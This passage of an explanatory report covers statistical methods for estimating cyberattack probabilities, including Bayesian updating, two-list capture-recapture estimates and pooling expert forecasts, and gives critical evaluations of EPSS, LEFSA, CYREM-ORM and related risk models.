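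The analyst has to define the event, population and period, then convert each figure to match or drop it. If the event is an attack that encrypts data, the survey's 7% is too high. Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of ransomware attacks, so about 4% (0.56 × 7%) is a better starting point if respondents to both surveys meant the same thing by an attack. The Dutch figure would need adjusting for changes in ransomware since 2022. Without data for that adjustment, it is more useful as a rough check than as an input.

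Periods need care because a probability doesn't grow in proportion to time. Reversing the formula that turns a rate into a probability gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / t

A 10% chance over two years corresponds to a rate of 0.053 a year, which gives a yearly chance of 5.1%. Halving the 10% gives nearly the same answer, but scaling a probability in proportion to time fails when the probability is large. For example, multiplying a 90% chance over 30 days by 12 gives a yearly chance of 1,080%.

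The analyst also has to check whether sources share evidence. If two datasets include victims' names, matching the entries by company and date will find most duplicates. If they contain only totals, a list of contributors may help. For example, the national totals that NAIC publishes probably include Coalition's American policies, so the two claim rates are not fully independent. SaferAI took the recovery costs in its ransomware model from Sophos, so the model can't be used to confirm Sophos' figure.

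### Updating an expert estimate with incident counts

Bayesian updating starts with a prior, the probability distribution an analyst holds before seeing some data, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. In an invented example, experts think that a typical firm suffers 0.05 incidents a year, but they are unsure. A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose mean is a/b, can describe this uncertainty. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 40, the mean is 0.05 incidents a year and the 95% range runs from 0.006 to 0.14.

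The analyst then finds a record of four incidents in 200 firm-years (200 firms observed for one year, or 100 firms for two). If incidents are independent, the probability of seeing k incidents in T firm-years is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λT). The prior is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ). Multiplying the two gives λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The analyst therefore only has to add the incidents to the shape and the firm-years to the rate:

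posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + T) = (2 + 4) / (40 + 200) = 2.5%

The result lies between the experts' 5% and the data's 2%, but closer to the data because the prior carries only as much weight as 40 firm-years of records. The 95% range narrows to between 0.9% and 4.9%. If the experts had been much surer of their 5%, with a shape of 20 and a rate of 400, the result would have been 4%. The analyst should therefore base the prior's weight on the ranges the experts gave, not on personal preference.

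Counting the same evidence twice makes the result look too certain. If the analyst added the 200 firm-years again, perhaps because a second report reused them, the mean would fall only to 2.3%, but the range would narrow to 1.1% to 3.9% without any new information.

So far the calculation assumes that the record is complete. If firms detect only half of their incidents, 200 firm-years of records provide as much information as 100 firm-years of perfect ones:

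(2 + 4) / (40 + 0.5 × 200) = 4.3%

Doubling the four incidents to eight would give a similar mean of 4.2%. But it would treat four unobserved incidents as evidence, which would make the range too narrow.

In practice, nobody knows the detected share exactly. If it is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, the estimate is 6.7% for a share of 25% and 3.2% for a share of 75%. Four recorded incidents are almost equally probable in both cases, so the data shift the odds between them only from 50:50 to 52:48. The combined estimate is 5.0%, higher than the 4.3% for a known share of 50%, because a share of 25% raises the estimate by more than a share of 75% lowers it. The 95% range also widens, from 1.6–8.3% to about 1.4–12%.

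More records of the same kind would not settle the matter, so the analyst needs separate evidence about detection.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Comparing two incomplete lists can provide that evidence, as it did for the Dutch ransomware attacks. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂ and m appear on both, then

total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a regulator knows of 60 incidents, insurers know of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The regulator has 12 of the insurers' 40 cases, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be missing from both. The analyst can use 30% as the detected share when updating an estimate with the regulator's count.

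With only 12 matches, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265. If the analyst missed three of those matches because the lists spelled company names differently, the estimate would rise to 267.

As in the Dutch study, the lists also have to be independent, but they usually aren't, because serious incidents are more likely than minor ones to reach each list. Suppose there were 100 severe incidents, each with a 50% chance of reaching each list, and 400 minor ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list would have about 70 incidents, with about 26 on both, and the formula would give a total of 188 instead of 500. Applying it separately to severe and minor incidents would give the correct total.

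The formula can also overestimate the number of attacks. Leak sites mostly name victims who haven't paid, so they would overlap little with a list of ransom payments, and the estimate would be far too high. Analysts can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent.

### Discounting biased data

Some biased data are still informative enough to use at reduced weight. In the invented example with complete detection, the analyst's estimate was 2.5%. A security vendor now offers records of 30 incidents in 300 firm-years, a rate of 10%. Its customers may not be typical, since some firms buy protection after an attack.

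At full weight, the vendor's records would raise the estimate to 36 / 540, or 6.7%. Discounting multiplies both the incidents and the firm-years by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.1 reduces the records to three incidents in 30 firm-years, which gives an estimate of 9 / 270, or 3.3%.

A fixed weight fails when the biased source is very large. With 3,000 incidents in 30,000 firm-years, a weight of 0.1 would still let the vendor's data dominate, and the estimate would be 9.4%. As with the huge vaccination survey, the analyst should limit how much evidence the source can provide, whatever its size. One rough way is to calculate

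effective incidents = 1 / (1/k + s²)

where s is the typical size of the bias as a fraction of the rate. If the vendor's rate could easily be wrong by half, s is 0.5. The 30 incidents are then worth about 3.5, and 3,000 are worth only 4. The estimate comes to 3.5% with the small dataset and 3.6% with the large one.

Discounting reduces a source's influence but doesn't correct its bias. If a separate study showed that a vendor's customers suffer three times as many incidents as other firms, the analyst should divide the vendor's rate by three, then discount the result for any doubt about that factor.

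### Pooling probabilities

When sources provide only probabilities, without counts, the analyst needs a pooling rule. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a severe attack at 1%, 5% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 8.7%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

The three experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.051, which corresponds to a probability of 4.9%. A company that would buy a defence only if the risk were above 6% would buy it under the arithmetic rule but not under the geometric one.

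The arithmetic mean is easiest to defend when the estimates come from rival models and one of them is right. If each of the three experts is equally likely to have the right model, the overall probability is exactly the mean, 8.7%. The mean also gives consistent totals. If experts split severe attacks into those by criminals and those by states, averaging the estimates for each part and adding the results gives the same answer as averaging the experts' totals.

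The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have each judged the same event from partly different evidence. Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether the analyst updates the estimates before or after pooling them. If news triples everyone's odds, for example, the geometric mean gives 13.3% either way. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, updating before pooling gives 19.8% and updating afterward gives 22.2%.

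But the geometric rule is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the most optimistic expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, the pooled probability would fall from 4.9% to 1.1%, while the arithmetic mean would only fall from 8.7% to 8.3%. If any expert answered zero, the geometric result would also be zero. Analysts who use this rule should therefore ask experts to justify very low answers.

Both rules can use performance weights instead of equal ones, but neither accounts for how much evidence the experts share. If two experts start from a base rate of 5% and each reaches 20%, both rules give 20%, which is right if they read the same report. If their evidence were completely independent, the combined probability should be 54%, because each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75.

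### A forecast with regular outcomes

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is one of the few cybersecurity forecasts that people can check against frequent outcomes. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days, and covers flaws with a CVE number, an identifier in the main public catalogue. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes the scores daily, and the company Empirical Security maintains the model.

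EPSS combines open sources with industry data. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), its inputs include descriptions of each flaw, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks seen by sensors and honeypots (decoy systems). Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* also lists malware activity and mentions on hundreds of websites. A machine-learning model finds which combinations of these signals tend to come before exploitation. When Empirical Security launched version 4 in March 2025, it was seeing attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, so the model has plenty of outcomes to learn from.

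Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, the 2023 paper on version 3, reported 0.779 on what appears to be the same measure. Version 5's lower score doesn't mean the forecasts have become worse, because the company now collects data on more kinds of exploitation.

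Using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to choose which flaws to fix can reduce wasted work. Many companies rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher would have required fixing 50.7% of published flaws and covered 74.6% of those exploited in the next 30 days. Empirical Security calculates that companies using EPSS version 4 could cover about as many by fixing 6% of published flaws.

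Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 independently. They reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days:

| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS |
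|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Picking 5% of the flaws at random would have found about two of the 40. The CVSS results depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties, because thousands of flaws shared a score of 9.8. CVSS could not have found more than nine in 2025 however the ties were broken, so EPSS clearly did better that year. For early 2026, CVSS could have found anywhere from one to five depending on the tie-breaking, and 11 cases are too few to show which system was better.

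The test measures how well the scores rank flaws, not whether flaws with a 10% score are exploited 10% of the time. It also leaves out the fastest attacks, since CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30. Empirical Security reports that it improved the calibration of version 5, but Martinuz and Ceravolo tested only scores from version 4.

### What EPSS can miss

New flaws may have no EPSS score when a company needs one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked up 600 Microsoft flaws on the day Microsoft published the last batch and found no score for 142 of them. The gap seems to be short, because every flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo compared had a score a week after publication. Early scores can also change greatly. The score for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 64% after 30 days, and CISA listed the flaw the following March.

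Targeted attacks are harder to predict than widespread ones because they leave fewer traces. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) examined 245 flaws from CISA's catalogue and found that fixing everything with an EPSS score of at least 1% would have caught only about a third of them. Targeted attacks are also easily missed in the recorded outcomes. In describing a related commercial model, Empirical Security warns that a lack of observed activity doesn't mean that no attack happened. EPSS could therefore be well calibrated against the attacks its sensors detect and still underestimate the total.

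EPSS predicts whether a flaw will be exploited somewhere, not at a particular firm, which is its most important limit for estimating an organisation's risk. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws appear in attacks on no more than 0.02% of organisations. If a flaw has an EPSS score of 50% and attackers who exploited it would reach 0.02% of organisations, a randomly chosen organisation has about a 0.01% chance of facing the attack.

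### Updating EPSS with local data

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, propose adjusting EPSS for an organisation's own defences. They first ask experts what share of attacks each defence stops, and combine the answers with an arithmetic pool. The result is a beta distribution, which suits uncertain shares and has parameters α and β and a mean of α / (α + β). Tests of the defence then update it, much as incident counts updated the gamma distribution:

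Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + attacks stopped, β + attacks missed)

For example, experts might expect a firewall to stop 70% of attacks, expressed as a Beta(7, 3) prior. If the firewall then stops 22 of 40 simulated attacks, the posterior is Beta(29, 21), with a mean of 58%. The firewall would therefore be expected to miss 42% of attacks, so a flaw with an EPSS score of 10% would have an adjusted probability of 10% × 0.42, or 4.2%, over 30 days.

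Logs of real attacks are less reliable for updating the estimate. A firewall that stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the other 30% will log only successes. Shaffer and Voicu argue that the expert prior protects against this error, but the protection is weak. With the same Beta(7, 3) prior, 1,000 logged successes would raise the estimate to 99.7%. Simulated attacks are better evidence because the testers know how many they launched, although they can only simulate methods they know.

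Shaffer and Voicu then convert the 30-day probability into a daily rate. At a constant rate, 4.2% in 30 days becomes 41% in a year. But attackers tend to lose interest in older flaws, so they also offer a version in which the rate declines with age. They estimated the decline from how long 1,362 flaws took to enter CISA's catalogue. Under this version, a newly published flaw's yearly probability would be about 18%.

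Combining the rates for different flaws can cause further errors. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in one piece of software, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. If the flaws are treated as independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26%, but if exploitation of the flaws is strongly correlated, the chance could be close to 2%.

The larger problem is that adjusting for defences doesn't turn a worldwide probability into a local one. In the paper's invented example, an organisation with about 3,000 computers installs five updates that together remove 29.46 expected exploitations a day. That is more than 10,000 a year, far too many to be actual break-ins. The calculation in effect treats exploitation somewhere in the world as an attack on every computer with the flaw. Shaffer and Voicu acknowledge that global exploitation differs from local incidents, and suggest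 training models on local data. Until someone tests the method against real incidents, it is more useful for deciding which updates to install first than for estimating the probability of an attack.

### Predicting incidents on individual machines

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) uses local data from the start. Peters and Eian work for Mnemonic, a Norwegian company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. Their framework, LEFSA, estimates each machine's chance of being in a security incident the following week. Its inputs are the machine's exposure, software flaws, defences and recent threats, and whether it had an incident that week.

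The study used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines at 23 organisations. It selected a model using the earliest weeks, then repeatedly trained it on all the weeks so far and tested it on the next one. This tests the model's ability to forecast, because the model never had access to the outcomes it was predicting.

An affected machine had a higher predicted risk than an unaffected one 90% of the time on average, with weekly figures ranging from 82% to 95%. The reported accuracy of 99.87% is less impressive. Incidents occurred in only 0.134% of the weekly records, so predicting that no machine would ever have one would have been about as accurate.

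The evidence on calibration is also weaker than it looks. Peters and Eian describe the average gap between predicted and observed rates, 0.094 percentage points, as consistently low, but giving every machine a probability of zero would have produced a gap of only about 0.134 points. The calibration slope averaged the ideal value of 1 but ranged from 0.72 to 1.30, so the probabilities were too extreme in some weeks and too cautious in others.

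An incident in the current week was the best predictor of an incident in the next week. Some of the later incidents could be continuations of earlier ones, and Peters and Eian don't report how well a forecast would do if it used only whether the current week had an incident. Their outcomes are incident reports by Mnemonic's analysts, which can include false alarms and miss unnoticed attacks. These outcomes don't measure whether an incident caused a loss, despite the framework's name.

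The framework is also meant to add up the risks of individual machines into a risk for the whole organisation, but Peters and Eian haven't tested this part. The variance in the total number of affected machines was about 37 times what it would be if incidents were independent. One attack can hit many machines at once, which greatly changes the total risk. For 1,000 machines that each have a 0.134% chance of an incident, the chance that at least one is affected is 74% if incidents are independent, but about 13% if attacks always hit ten machines together.

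The same problem affects the gamma-Poisson update. If the four incidents in the earlier example all came from one attack on a shared supplier, they would be closer to one observation than to four, and the range around the 2.5% estimate would be much too narrow.

### Models shown only on past cases

Xin, He and colleagues (2026), in *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management (CYREM-ORM)*, start from threat intelligence, which is organised information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use. For each group of attackers, the model multiplies seven scores between 0 and 1:

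chance of a loss = contact × capability × motivation × goals × location × sector × vulnerability

For example, a group that mainly attacks the organisation's industry scores 1 for sector, and a group that attacks it only as a secondary target scores 0.8. The model uses the result as the yearly probability of a loss. It then simulates many years, drawing the cost of each loss from ranges based on incidents at comparable companies.

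The scores help sort threats, but nothing connects them to how often attacks happen. A group that scores 0.8 on all seven factors has a 21% chance of causing a loss, while one that scores 0.5 has a 0.8% chance. Rating the same group "moderate" instead of "high" on every factor could lower the probability by a factor of 27.

The contact score has a more basic flaw. When an organisation has counts of how often each group has made contact, the formula gives the most active group a score of 1 and the least active a score of 0. If three groups made contact 10, 40 and 50 times, the first would score 0, so the model would assign zero probability to a loss caused by that group.

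Xin and colleagues tested the model on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which exposed the data of about 147 million people. Three experts used public information to supply missing values. The researchers report that the model's loss estimates fell within the published range of $1.38 billion to $2 billion. This shows that the calculation can produce a plausible cost, but the experts were working on a famous breach whose outcome was already public. They also chose the criminal group FIN7 as a representative attacker, whereas the United States later charged four members of China's military.

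Even a perfect match on the cost of the Equifax breach would not test the model's probability estimate, because a single breach is compatible with a yearly chance of 5% or 50%. The researchers used their other two cases, an education company in China and a British retailer, to examine whether the model helps technical and business staff discuss risk. They did not test whether its probabilities are right.

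*Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025) applies its model to scenarios including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each known flaw, the model uses the highest of three values: the flaw's EPSS score, an estimate from past EPSS scores of the probability that attackers have already exploited it, and 1 if it is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. This is deliberately cautious and may suit engineers protecting a power grid, but an insurer could not use the result as a likelihood, because a flaw in the catalogue gets a probability of 100% even if attackers have used it against only a handful of organisations.

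In *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs*, Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues (2026) used assessments of 22 small organisations to link security weaknesses to possible outcomes. The main links stayed the same when they left out any one organisation. This check shows that the links are stable but doesn't test the model's forecasts, and the researchers describe the model as a summary of their sample, not a way to predict incidents elsewhere.

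Testing CYREM-ORM as a forecast would require recording its probabilities for many companies before the year begins. If the average probability for 200 companies is 5%, about ten losses are expected. Thirty would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too low, unless many came from a single attack. The test should also compare the model with a simple base rate for companies of the same size and industry, because the model's extra work is justified only if it predicts losses more accurately.
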